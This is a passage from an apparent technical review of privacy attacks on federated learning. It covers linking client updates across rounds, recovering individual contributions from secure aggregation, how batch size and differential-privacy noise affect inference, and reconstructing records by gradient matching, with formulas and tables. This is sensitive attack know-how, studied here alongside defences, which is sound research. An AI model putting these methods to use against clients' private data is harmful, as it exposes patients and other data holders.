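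An adversary can train one classifier on the entire sequence of updates instead of scoring each round separately. The classifier can learn which rounds are more reliable and how their errors are related, so it doesn't need the independence assumption. Because the full sequence is a long input, Nakarmi and colleagues use only the model's last layer, which has separate parameters for each class, and join its changes over 50 rounds into one vector.

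This reduced the attack's input from almost three million numbers to 4,800 on the data set with the most links, a network of products, and cut the time to train the attack model from 184 seconds to 0.4. The shorter input also gave more accurate class shares in 16 of the 20 combinations of data set and class mix, measured by the total difference from the true shares. More data about each client did not help an attack model with only a limited number of examples to learn from.

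Those examples take a lot of computation to produce. One simulated training run of 50 rounds with ten clients yields only ten sequences, while Li and colleagues' adversary can form thousands of batches for each round from the same few records. The simulated runs also produce models that differ from the real one, so Nakarmi and colleagues' classifier must rely on patterns that hold in any run, whereas a classifier trained separately for each round uses the real model of that round.

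As a compromise, the adversary could compute the gradient of every shadow batch on all the real models it has saved, score each round with its own classifier, and train a small second classifier on the list of scores. With ten rounds and two possible answers, the second classifier has only ten inputs. It could learn to ignore useless late rounds and discount repeated evidence. Training it would require shadow records that were not used to train the first classifiers.

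### Many rounds are different from many local steps

In federated averaging, the server sees only a client's total change to the model in each round, so fifty local steps in one round give the adversary a single observation. If the client instead takes one step in each of fifty rounds, the adversary gets fifty observations and knows the exact model from which each was computed.

If the two patients' hospital takes both training steps locally, the server sees only the total rises of 0.2355, 0.0542 and 0.0542 in the parameters. It cannot tell how much of each rise came from each step, so it cannot calculate the ages from the change between steps. Many pairs of ages, combined with suitable lengths of stay, would produce the same totals.

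Published experiments use "round" to mean different things. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the adversary observes the gradient of one batch per round, and the model trains for one pass over the whole data set between observed rounds. In Nakarmi and colleagues' attack, the adversary observes a change in the model each round, which can cover several passes over the client's own data. Ten rounds in one study are not equivalent to ten in the other, so a comparison also has to report the number of local steps.

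Client sampling also reduces the number of observations per client. If the server picks a tenth of the clients in each round, each client sends five updates on average over 50 rounds.

### Linking updates from the same client

To combine rounds, an adversary must know which updates came from the same client. Some systems hide this with a shuffler, a service between the clients and the server that passes on the updates without identifying their senders. The attack in *IntraShuffler* links each client's updates across rounds, using the fact that they tend to point in similar directions because the client's data stay broadly the same.

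The clients in this attack add random noise to their updates and tell the server how much, so that it can give noisier updates less weight. The server, which is the adversary, uses these declared amounts to train a model that removes part of the noise. The server then matches each update to the one from another round whose direction is most similar.

In the experiments, the server picked 20 of 200 clients in each of 50 rounds. The nearest match came from the right client 18% of the time without the noise-removal step and 76% of the time with it. The cleaned updates were usually accurate enough to recognise a client, even though their average cosine similarity to the true updates was only 0.45, where 1 would mean the same direction.

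When 24% of the links are wrong, the adversary adds up some evidence from other clients. If those clients were random and the two answers equally common, the wrongly linked updates would contribute nothing on average, and the separation would fall by about a quarter. The real loss may be smaller because the method picks the most similar update, so its errors probably fall on clients with similar data, who are more likely to share the secret.

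These figures come from a closed setting in which the adversary looks for matches only within a fixed window of rounds. Linking should be harder with many more candidates. The defence in *IntraShuffler* mixes individual parameters from different clients, so that no update the server receives comes from a single client. This reduced matching to almost chance level.

### Undoing secure aggregation

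Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution to a single round in a sum, but the participants change between rounds, and the differences between the sums can expose individual contributions.

Suppose three hospitals each send one number, which stays the same in every round, and the server sees only each round's total. The total is 5 in the first round, when hospitals 1 and 2 take part, 7 in the second, with hospitals 2 and 3, and 6 in the third, with hospitals 1 and 3. The three totals add up to 18 and count each hospital twice, so the hospitals' numbers sum to 9. Subtracting each round's total from 9 gives the absent hospital's number, so the server learns that hospital 1 sent 2, hospital 2 sent 3 and hospital 3 sent 4, even though no hospital took part alone.

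With many clients, each round gives the server one equation per model parameter, and the unknowns are the clients' contributions, so the server needs at least as many rounds as clients. It also has to know who took part in each one. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Disaggregation* that the server can work this out from routine device statistics, such as how many times a phone trained during each block of ten rounds. Their method searches for a pattern of participation that fits both these counts and the observed sums.

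In simulations with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, Lam and colleagues perfectly recovered which clients took part in which rounds, using 512 rounds for 256 clients and 2,048 rounds for 1,024 clients. With only as many rounds as clients, they recovered nothing. The attack generally needed more rounds when more clients took part in each one, because each sum combined more clients' updates.

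Their main experiments gave the server an important advantage, because it sent out the same model in every round. The clients' updates then stayed nearly constant, as in the example with the three hospitals. A server that does this no longer follows the normal training protocol. When Lam and colleagues let the model change as usual, with 100 clients and 200 rounds, the result depended on how much training each client did before reporting. They varied the number of records, the batch size and the number of passes. Multiplying these out into local steps gives a simple pattern:

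| Local steps per update | Share of participation pattern recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

These figures are for a step size of 0.001. With a step size of 0.01, the attack usually failed even after little local training, because the updates changed too much from round to round. An honest-but-curious server was therefore a danger only to clients whose updates were small.

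Kerkouche and colleagues assume a stronger adversary. They argue that the server already knows who took part because it picks the participants. The older approach would then estimate each client's average update by linear regression and run an inference attack on the result. But an update can have thousands or millions of values, and the estimation errors add up across them.

Their method avoids this by estimating one number per client instead of a whole update. The server trains a detector for each round on shadow data, and the detector reduces an update to a single score, which is a weighted sum of the update's numbers. The score of a sum of updates therefore equals the sum of their scores, so the server can calculate each round's total score from the aggregate and use these totals to solve for each client's number. It gives more weight to rounds in which the detector works well.

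Finally, it looks for the set of yes-or-no answers, one per client, that makes the observed totals most likely. It uses the distribution of scores in each round, so an early round with well-separated scores gets more weight than a late round with overlapping scores. Kerkouche and colleagues report more accurate membership inference than with the older approach. The server does not alter the training, so clients cannot detect the attack.

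Secure aggregation still makes the adversary's task much harder. Suppose ten of 100 clients take part in each round, and each client's score varies independently from one round to the next. Each round's total then includes the random variation of all ten clients. Even with far more rounds than clients, an adversary using simple regression on these totals needs about 11 times as many rounds to estimate a client's average score as precisely as a server that sees individual updates.

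These attacks may not work on large deployments. Google's Japanese keyboard model had more than twice as many devices in a single round as it had training rounds, so the equations have no unique solution. Kerkouche and colleagues use a form of regression that still gives an answer in this case, but it does so by shrinking the estimates towards zero. A group of 20 hospitals that trains for several hundred rounds is much more exposed.

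*Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) proposes that the server divide the clients into fixed groups whose members always take part together. If hospitals 1 and 2 appear only as a pair, the server can learn the sum of their contributions but never either one alone, however many rounds it observes. According to the review *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), selecting participants at random lets the server reconstruct all clients' models after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients. The review adds that stronger protection through fixed groups reduces the average number of participants per round, which slows training.

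## Batch size when the whole batch shares the secret

Averaging more records into each gradient before sending it is another way to hide people. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) recommends larger batches as a simple and effective defence against reconstruction attacks, and *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) also found images harder to rebuild from larger batches. But all four of Li and colleagues' inference attacks got stronger as batches grew. These findings are consistent because only the inference attacks targeted something that every record in the batch shared.

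### One formula for both effects

Suppose the adversary reduces a gradient to a single score, a weighted sum of its values, as the linear classifier in the section on shadow data does. Scores vary between records with a standard deviation of 1, and a record that carries the secret scores higher by Δ on average. Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of an averaged gradient is the average of the records' scores.

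If m of the k records carry the secret, the average score rises by mΔ/k. The average of k independent scores has a variance of 1/k and therefore a standard deviation of 1/√k. Dividing the rise by this standard deviation gives the separation:

d = (mΔ/k) ÷ (1/√k) = mΔ/√k

When the whole batch shares the secret, m = k and d = Δ√k, because the signal stays the same size while the noise shrinks as k grows. When only one record carries the secret, m = 1 and d = Δ/√k, because the signal shrinks faster than the noise.

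The formula for the second case changes slightly if the adversary already knows everything else about the target record. Only the other k − 1 records then vary, so d = Δ/√(k − 1). Δ can also be much larger with this knowledge. A typical woman and a typical man may differ by only 0.25 standard deviations, but two versions of one known record, with and without a rare diagnosis, could differ by 4.

| Who carries the secret | Batch size | Separation d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
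|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record, Δ = 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2% |
| | 16 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| | 64 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| One known record, Δ = 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| | 17 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| | 65 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derive the same law for membership inference on an average of n records. Their leakage score is the squared distance, in standard deviations, between the target record and the population mean, divided by n. The separation d is the square root of that score, so a record 4 standard deviations from the mean has d = 1 when n = 16.

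Their result also shows that a big batch may not hide a record from someone who has a copy of it. A gradient's squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is a sum over its values, and each independent value adds 1 on average. With 10,000 independent values, an ordinary record is about 100 standard deviations from the mean, and d is still 10 in a batch of 100. Real gradient values are correlated, so the effective number of independent values is smaller. The adversary also has to estimate the mean and covariance of the gradients from its own data, as the attack in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) does.

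Melis and colleagues found that larger batches also weaken their membership attack, which looks for a record's words or places in the batch. On health-related reviews, precision fell from 92% with batches of 32 to 62% with batches of 512. On location data, it fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000. The attack still found every member, but larger batches contain more words, so more reviews outside the batch happen to have all their words in it.

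*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a batch is harder to reconstruct when many of its records have the same label, because their gradients are similar. The shared label should be easier to infer from such a batch.

### The batch-size experiment

Li and colleagues varied the batch size for attribute, property and distribution inference on the Adult census data and for user inference on the CREMA-D speech recordings. Consistent with the formula, they explain that the attacks improve because a larger batch amplifies what the records share and suppresses what varies between them. Distribution inference also improves because the number of records with the property differs more between neighbouring ranges when the batch is large.

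A larger batch helped the adversary in user inference. The sample batches from the five candidates also have k records, so doubling k doubles both the batch behind the observed gradient and the number of records the adversary holds from each candidate. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra auxiliary data.

The formula also predicts that observing many rounds helps most at a moderate batch size. In the experiment, the gain was largest at a batch size of four for attribute and property inference. The next table assumes Δ = 0.5 and ten rounds whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, which multiplies d by 1.64. These inputs are illustrative rather than measured.

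| Batch size | AUROC, one round | AUROC, ten rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With very small batches, each round reveals too little for ten rounds to help much, while with large batches a single round is enough. The location of the peak depends on Δ. It is at four records here, but would be at about 19 if Δ were 0.25.

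### Mixed batches

Most real batches are mixed. If a fraction f of the records carries the secret, then m = fk and

d = fΔ√k

With Δ = 0.25 and 64 records, the AUROC falls from 0.92 when all the records carry the secret to 0.76 when half do and 0.64 when a quarter do. To make up for halving f, the adversary needs a batch four times as large. Larger batches stop helping the adversary if the number of carriers grows only as fast as √k. For example, d is the same with 4 carriers in a batch of 16 as with 8 in a batch of 64. If the number of carriers grows more slowly, larger batches protect the secret.

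*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) criticises earlier work for testing arbitrary pairs of proportions, such as 42% men against 59%, and instead examines how different two proportions must be for an adversary to tell them apart. For gradients, setting f in the formula to the difference between the two proportions gives a rough answer. With Δ = 0.25, an adversary needs about 2,200 records to tell 42% men from 59% with 84% success, but only 64 to tell 100% from 0% with the same success.

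Melis and colleagues tested mixed batches of face photographs. The model learned to recognise gender, and the adversary tried to detect whether a particular person was in the batch. For three of the five people tested, the AUROC was above 0.8 when half the photographs showed that person, and it approached 1 as the share rose. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to d = 1.19. Under the formula, d should double when all the photographs show the person, which gives an AUROC of 0.95.

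Their experiments with more participants provide a better check. Only the target's data had the property, so each additional participant added noise but no signal. With 12 participants, the adversary saw the combined gradient of the 11 others, and the AUROC was around 0.8 for inferring both race and sunglasses. If the formula is right, removing the ten irrelevant participants should multiply d by √11, from 1.19 to 3.9, and raise the AUROC above 0.99. In the experiments with two participants, the AUROC was 1.0 for both properties.

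The formula fits text less well. Some authors remained easy to identify among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. Averaging shrinks the values in a rare word's row of the gradient but doesn't make them zero.

### Newer evidence and real clients

More recent evidence is indirect. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that an adversary who can barely guess one person's attribute from an encoded record may still estimate how common the attribute is in a large batch, because the errors average out. That adversary has to average over the records itself, whereas a client that shares a gradient has already averaged over its batch.

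*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tested membership inference on summaries that institutions compute from their donors' cells. The AUROC was 0.98 with 20 donors per site and 0.61 with 130. The single-record law predicts a drop from 0.98 to 0.79 at 130 donors, so large sites leaked less than expected. The paper attributes the leak at small sites to summaries that overfit their few donors. Combining the sites' summaries cryptographically reduced membership leakage but did not remove a pattern common to the population. A classifier could still predict donors' ancestry from their scores on the combined result with an AUROC of 0.81.

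In their experiment, Li and colleagues draw each batch from the whole pool of people with the secret, so the records have nothing else in common. A real hospital's patients may also be older than average, poorer, or examined with the same scanner. The attack in *IntraShuffler* uses such differences to link a client's updates, but for an adversary trying to infer the patients' sex, they are noise that a larger batch does not remove, which limits the √k law.

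If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two records from the same client, among clients with the same secret, the separation becomes

d = Δ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

This is the formula for correlated rounds with records in place of rounds. With Δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.05, the AUROC is 0.70 for 16 records and 0.76 for 64, and it never exceeds 0.79 however large the batch. A researcher can include this effect by building each batch from one real hospital, region or household instead of from a shuffled pool.

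### Noise that hides a record but not a group

Training with differential privacy usually adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients and then divides by k. The noise is large enough to hide one record, and its size doesn't depend on the batch. If s is its standard deviation in the units of the score, the sum has a variance of k + s², and the separation for a shared secret is

d = kΔ / √(k + s²)

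When k is much smaller than s², this grows in proportion to k, which is faster than it would without noise. Once k is much larger than s², the noise has little effect. The table uses s = 16, with Δ = 0.25 for the shared secret and Δ = 4 for one known record, and ignores the effect of clipping on Δ.

| Batch size | Shared secret, no noise | Shared secret, noise | One record, no noise | One record, noise |
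|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The noise keeps the AUROC for the single record at 0.57 or below at every batch size, as a record-level guarantee should. The same noise hides the shared secret almost completely in a batch of 16 but barely hides it in a batch of 256. People who train models with differential privacy often choose large batches because the noise then interferes less with learning. It also interferes less with the inference attack, because both the model and the attack use what the records have in common.

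The formal guarantee weakens in the same way. The factor that limits the effect of one record, e^ε, becomes e^(kε) for a group of k records. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one record and about 600 for a group of 64. This is a worst-case limit, so the actual leak may be much smaller. *Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of gradient leakage, includes this group guarantee but notes that it is not commonly used in practice.

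Ma and colleagues tried to infer the class mix of clients that each held 3,000 to 5,000 images and used local differential privacy, adding noise to their updates before sending them. As ε fell from 5 to 1, the total difference between the predicted and true class shares rose only from about 0.15 to about 0.25, out of a possible 2. Over the same range, the accuracy of the client's model fell from 86% to 50%, so the noise badly degraded the model before it hid the class mix.

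The attack's strength depends on where the noise is added as well as how much there is. In Li and colleagues' formula, as printed, each record's gradient gets separate noise before summing. The noise on the sum therefore grows as √k, and it lowers d for a shared secret by the same factor at every batch size. The same is true in Azize and Basu's analysis of noisy averages. A client can instead clip its whole averaged gradient and add noise of a fixed size, which doesn't shrink as the batch grows.

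Suppose all three methods are set so that an attack on the shared secret has an AUROC of 0.57 with 16 records. With 256 records, the AUROC is 0.98 for noise on the sum, 0.75 for noise on each record and still 0.57 for noise on the average. Only noise on the average keeps protecting the group, but it also reduces accuracy the most because the model gains less from the extra records. A report on noise and batch size therefore has to give the exact formula, since the same σ can describe very different amounts of protection.

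An alternative is to define the guarantee around the secret itself. Pufferfish privacy asks the data holder to list the facts it wants to hide, such as whether the patients are women or men, and the possible relationships between those facts and the data. It then requires the output to be almost equally likely under either fact. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) adapts this to training with clipped gradients by limiting how far a change in the secret can move each update, with the aim of avoiding the large amounts of noise that the worst-case group bound requires. Unlike ordinary differential privacy, this protection depends on the data holder describing the relationships correctly.

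### When the adversary does not know the batch size

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the adversary builds shadow batches of exactly the same size as the real batch. This is often realistic, because a server that weights clients by how much data they have must know the size of each data set, and in federated SGD the client's whole data set is the batch. But Ma and colleagues assume that clients keep this number private, and an eavesdropper may not know it either.

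A wrong guess of k does little harm to the ranking. The average gradients of women and men don't depend on k, so the direction of the line between them and its midpoint stay the same. An adversary can therefore still do well when the two answers are equally likely. But the spread of the scores does depend on k, so a wrong guess changes the thresholds and probabilities that the adversary calculates from that spread.

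With Δ = 0.25 again, an adversary that wants a 1% FPR but assumes 64 records when the batch has 16 expects scores to vary half as much as they do. It sets its threshold too low, and its actual FPR is 12%. If it assumes 16 records when the batch has 64, its threshold is too high, and it finds 0.4% of the real cases instead of the 37% it would find with the correct batch size. Its stated confidence is also wrong, because the logarithm of the odds is proportional to k. Assuming four times the actual number of records turns odds of 3 to 1 into 81 to 1.

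A wrong guess of k may hurt a random forest more than this simple classifier. Li and colleagues' shortened gradients keep only the largest of several values, which tends to be higher when the noise is stronger, so small batches produce different inputs from large ones even when the average gradient is the same. If the client sends a sum instead of an average, the whole gradient also scales with k, and a wrong guess shifts every score.

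The adversary can estimate k from the length of the gradient. Let μ be the average gradient over the population and V the total variance of one record's gradient, summed over all its values. Averaging k records gives an expected squared length of

‖μ‖² + V/k

The adversary estimates ‖μ‖² and V from shadow records on the current model and solves for the batch size k. If ‖μ‖² = 1 and V = 64, a squared length of 5 implies a batch of 16. The estimate is accurate for small batches but poor for large ones, because V/k is then small and an error in ‖μ‖² matters more. If the true value of ‖μ‖² is 1.1, the batch of 16 becomes 16.4, but a squared length of 1.25 implies 427 records instead of 256.

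The adversary tends to underestimate the batch size of unusual clients. If a hospital's patients differ from the shadow population, for example, its average gradient will often be longer than μ, and the adversary will mistake the extra length for noise. The formula applies to one gradient from one batch. When a client trains for many steps, the adversary has to simulate the training, as Ma and colleagues do.

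The adversary can avoid committing to one number by building shadow batches of several plausible sizes and training a classifier for each. It then weights their likelihoods by how probable each size is:

P(g | a) = P(k = 16) × P(g | a, k = 16) + P(k = 64) × P(g | a, k = 64) + …

If the client uses the same batch size in every round, the adversary should combine the rounds separately for each candidate size and then take the weighted sum over sizes. Summing over sizes within each round would let the size change between rounds and lose what the adversary learned about it from earlier gradients. To measure how much the adversary gains from knowing the batch size k, a researcher can run the attack on the same private batches with the true size, an estimated size and a mixture of sizes.

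## Recovering single records from a batch

A larger batch makes any single record harder to detect, with a separation that shrinks as 1/√k for batch size k. A reconstruction attack must also recover every record in the batch at once. Its success depends on whether the adversary knows the batch size, the labels, the statistics of the data inside the network, and what typical records look like.

### Gradient matching

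Most reconstruction attacks use the gradient matching described at the start. In its general form, for a batch of k records, the adversary looks for candidates x₁ to x_k that minimise

D(G(x₁, …, x_k), g) + λ · R(x₁, …, x_k)

Here g is the observed gradient, and G is the average gradient of the candidates on the same model. D measures the mismatch between them. The original 2019 attack uses the squared distance, and Geiping and colleagues' version uses one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients. R penalizes implausible candidates, with weight λ. For photographs, R is usually the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noise and low for smooth images.

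At each step of the search, the adversary changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. The search typically takes 10,000 steps or more.

The penalty is a prior in another form. Suppose the client adds normal noise with standard deviation s to its gradient. By Bayes' rule, the most probable candidates are those that minimise

‖G − g‖² − 2s² · log P(x₁, …, x_k)

so λR takes the place of −2s² log P. A smoothness penalty amounts to a belief that smooth images are more likely, and an adversary who sees a noisier gradient should give that belief more weight.

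### A layer's gradient is a mixture of its inputs

In this example, the two patients from the start of the report have a third field, the number of earlier hospital stays, so patient A is (3, 1, 0) and patient B is (5, 1, 2). Their records enter a fully connected layer with three units. Each unit has an error signal for each patient, and its weight gradient is the average of error times record over the two patients.

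| Unit | Error for A | Error for B | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 | (−13, −3, −4) | −3 | (4.33, 1, 1.33) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | (7, 2, 1) | 2 | (3.5, 1, 0.5) |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | (3.5, 0.5, 2) | 0.5 | (7, 1, 4) |

Each row of the weight gradient is a mixture of the same two records, so any one of the three rows can be computed from the other two. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, which here is 2, the number of patients. In general, the rank equals the batch size k if the layer has at least k active units, the records have at least k fields, and neither the records nor their error signals are combinations of one another. Random noise on the gradient makes all the rows independent, so the adversary can no longer find the batch size by counting independent rows.

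The last column holds error-weighted averages of the two records, as in the first patient example. The weights add up to 1 (1/3 and 2/3 for unit 1, −1 and 2 for unit 3), so each average lies on the straight line through A and B, whose points have the form (3 + t, 1, t). The adversary now knows that both patients are women and that each one's age in decades is three more than her number of earlier stays. It doesn't know that t is 0 for one patient and 2 for the other, and has to get that from the rest of the network's gradient or from a prior. For instance, the number of earlier stays must be whole, which rules out most of the line.

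Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use layer gradients to narrow the search in gradient matching. A batch of 16 small colour photographs from CIFAR10 has 49,152 unknown pixel values. The first layer's weight gradient restricts each photograph to mixtures of 16 known patterns, which leaves 256 unknown coefficients for the batch. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient reduces this to 240. They call the first constraint linear and the second affine. Their "hard" attacks search only among these mixtures, while their "soft" attacks search over all pixel values and penalise candidates that fall outside the mixtures. Both attacks also apply the constraint to the inputs of later layers.

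### How the error grows with the batch

Bouros and Liavas tested the attacks on a network of three fully connected layers with 512 units in each hidden layer. They measured error with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look and is zero for identical images. The table covers attacks on CIFAR10 photographs by an adversary who knows the batch size but not the labels.

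| Attack | k = 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching as in Geiping and colleagues | 0.206 | 0.350 | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.162 | 0.205 | 0.286 | 0.517 | 0.577 |
| Soft affine | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.474 | 0.587 |

The earlier Cocktail Party Attack treats one layer's gradient like a recording of several voices and tries to separate them. All three attacks do much worse with 256 records than with 16, and at 256 the extra knowledge in the soft affine attack no longer helps. One likely reason is that the number of unknown coefficients grows roughly with the square of the batch size, from 240 for 16 photographs to 65,280 for 256. The soft affine attack has a lower error at 32 than at 16, possibly because these attacks sometimes find one photograph twice and miss another. Each figure is an average over only five batches.

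The mixture trick needs enough active units. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, at most ten units in the second layer were active when the network used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. With batches of 32, the soft affine attack's error was 0.366. The error fell to 0.062 when Bouros and Liavas replaced ReLU with a variant that lets small negative values through. The Cocktail Party Attack, which relies on a single layer, had an error of 0.182 with both functions.

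*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* gives a theoretical upper bound on reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values per image. But this error is the distance between the whole true batch and its reconstruction, which grows at that rate even when the average error per pixel stays the same. The bound also assumes a bowl-shaped objective with a single minimum, while real gradient matching has many minima. So it does not explain why, in the experiments, each image is reconstructed less accurately in larger batches.

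### Guessing the batch size

An adversary who cannot read the batch size from the rank has to guess how many records to look for. Bouros and Liavas ran the same attacks with wrong guesses. For a true batch size of 16, the errors on CIFAR10 were:

| Attack | Assumes 12 | Assumes 16 | Assumes 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching as in Geiping and colleagues | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.155 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.192 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
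| Soft affine | 0.236 | 0.161 | 0.034 |

Guessing too small a batch size hurt every attack. At a true size of 128, several attacks that assumed 112 did worse than the best 112 reconstructions from a run with the correct size. Their scores appeared to improve only because they covered 112 reconstructions. Guessing too high often helped, because an attack with room for extra reconstructions can find the same photograph twice without losing another one. The soft affine attack no longer benefited at a true size of 128, where assuming 160 raised its error slightly, from 0.474 to 0.483.

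The scoring favours high guesses of the batch size. When the attack produced 32 images for a batch of 16, Bouros and Liavas compared them with the true photographs and counted only the best 16. This selection lowers the average error even if the attempts are no better. A real adversary doesn't have the true photographs. Bouros and Liavas argue that it can usually discard the bad images by eye, since the extra ones are mostly duplicates or noise. That seems right for photographs, but a wrong row of a hospital table can look as plausible as a correct one.

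Despite this result, an adversary who knows that the batch size is 16 can do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can also run the attack with 32 places and then discard exactly 16 images.

### Labels

In a classifier, the last layer's gradient reveals a lot about the labels. The bias gradient for a class is the average probability that the model gives the class, minus the share of the batch that belongs to it:

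bias gradient for class j = p̄_j − n_j/k

With a single record, only the true class has a negative bias gradient. In a batch of 32 records, if a class has a bias gradient of −0.15 and an average predicted probability of 0.10, its share of the batch is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, or eight records. The adversary has to estimate the average probability, so it can miscount. Du and colleagues point out that labels can themselves be sensitive, for example when they record what someone has bought.

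Bouros and Liavas measured how much knowing the labels helps reconstruction on VGG-16, an image classifier whose last layers are fully connected. Their attack recovers the features that enter those layers, and turning the features into an image would take a further step. The table gives the cosine similarity between true and recovered features, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attack | k = 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
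|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard linear, labels unknown | 0.922 | 0.863 | 0.791 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| Hard linear, labels known | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.957 |
| Cocktail Party Attack, which does not use labels | 0.948 | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.919 |

The hard linear attack gets much worse as the batch grows if the attacker lacks the labels, but it beats the Cocktail Party Attack at every batch size when the attacker has them. In small batches, assuming more records than the batch contains can partly make up for missing labels. When the attack assumed 32 records instead of the true 16, it scored 0.999 without labels, although this score again counts only the best 16 outputs.

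Many studies give the adversary the labels. An attack that needs them may do worse when it has to infer them from a batch with many records of the same class, where it is hardest to tell how many records have each label.

### Normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the batch's mean from each feature, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and keeps running averages of both statistics. If the client sends these running averages along with its gradient, the adversary can look for images that produce the same statistics inside the network.

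Earlier attacks used the running averages as they were. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, noticed that the server can do better, because it sent out the old averages itself. With the usual settings,

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean

and therefore

batch mean = 10 × new average − 9 × old average

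If a feature's running average gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 and moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the feature's mean in the private batch was 5.0. An attack that targets 2.3 instead is matching a value that mostly reflects other people's data. A similar calculation recovers the variance. Both calculations are exact only if the client takes a single training step.

Valadi and colleagues compared three adversaries on batches of 16 CIFAR10 photographs. One used these exact statistics, and another used the running averages unchanged. The third saw no statistics from the client and computed them from a batch of its own images, which they call a proxy. They scored the reconstructions with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They tested two versions of ResNet18, an older image classifier, that differ only in whether normalization comes before or after the other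 operations in each block.

| Reference statistics | Normalization before | Normalization after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, calculated from the running averages | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Proxy, from the adversary's own images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Running averages as sent | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The proxy worked better than the client's own running averages, but Valadi and colleagues picked the proxy batch that gave the best reconstructions, which a real adversary could not do without the original images. All the SSIM scores are very low, and they don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Recognisable images from one network scored 0.040, while meaningless images from the other scored 0.041, so Valadi and colleagues also judged the images by eye.

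The client's normalization method mattered more than the adversary's statistics. In the network where the attack had failed, it succeeded once the client normalized with fixed averages instead of its own batch's statistics. Fixed statistics make the gradient a simpler function of the image, so it is easier to invert.

### Learned priors and what the gradient adds

A generator is a stronger prior than smoothness. It is a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic image. The adversary searches over these numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks like a photograph. Wu and colleagues' learned attack, described in the section on shadow data, instead uses similar knowledge to train a network that maps gradients directly to images.

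Realistic output is not evidence of a leak. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* finds that attacks searching over a fixed generator's inputs produce images of high visual quality but don't recover the originals. Such an attack might produce a convincing face of the right sex and age that belongs to nobody in the batch. The baseline guess for reconstruction is the best image the adversary could produce without the gradient.

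Valadi and colleagues devised a test to separate the two contributions. They mixed the true image with random noise in varying proportions and ran the attack to completion from each mixture. If the gradient contains enough information, the attack should reach the true image from any starting point; otherwise, the result should be only as good as the starting mixture.

Valadi and colleagues ran the test on five modern image networks adapted to small CIFAR10 photographs. Two transformers, Swin-T and SwinV2-T, gave accurate reconstructions from any starting point, including pure noise. With ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the results became steadily worse as the starting point became noisier. For MaxViT-T, the LPIPS error rose from 0.014 to 0.131. The attack did improve on its noisy starting points, but the researchers attribute much of that improvement to the smoothness penalty, which removes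 noise from any image.

They treat the test as an upper limit on what a prior can contribute, because no realistic prior reveals the target's own pixels. A generator might still exceed that limit, because it constrains every step of the search, whereas a starting image influences only the beginning.

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, a generator fails to make up for information missing from the gradient. The clients fine-tune a vision transformer with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so the server sees a much shorter gradient. Even with a generator trained on similar images, different starting points led to different reconstructions with nearly the same gradient, some with the right patches in the wrong places. The researchers then had the server follow the protocol but prescribe an architecture that leaks more, with extra trainable parameters that encode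 each patch's position. On single CIFAR10 images, this cut the typical pixel error by a factor of about three.

### Several local steps

When a client takes several local steps before reporting, there may be no single model on which its records would produce the observed update. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, write the problem as

(starting model − final model) / (step size × number of steps) = average of the gradients at each step

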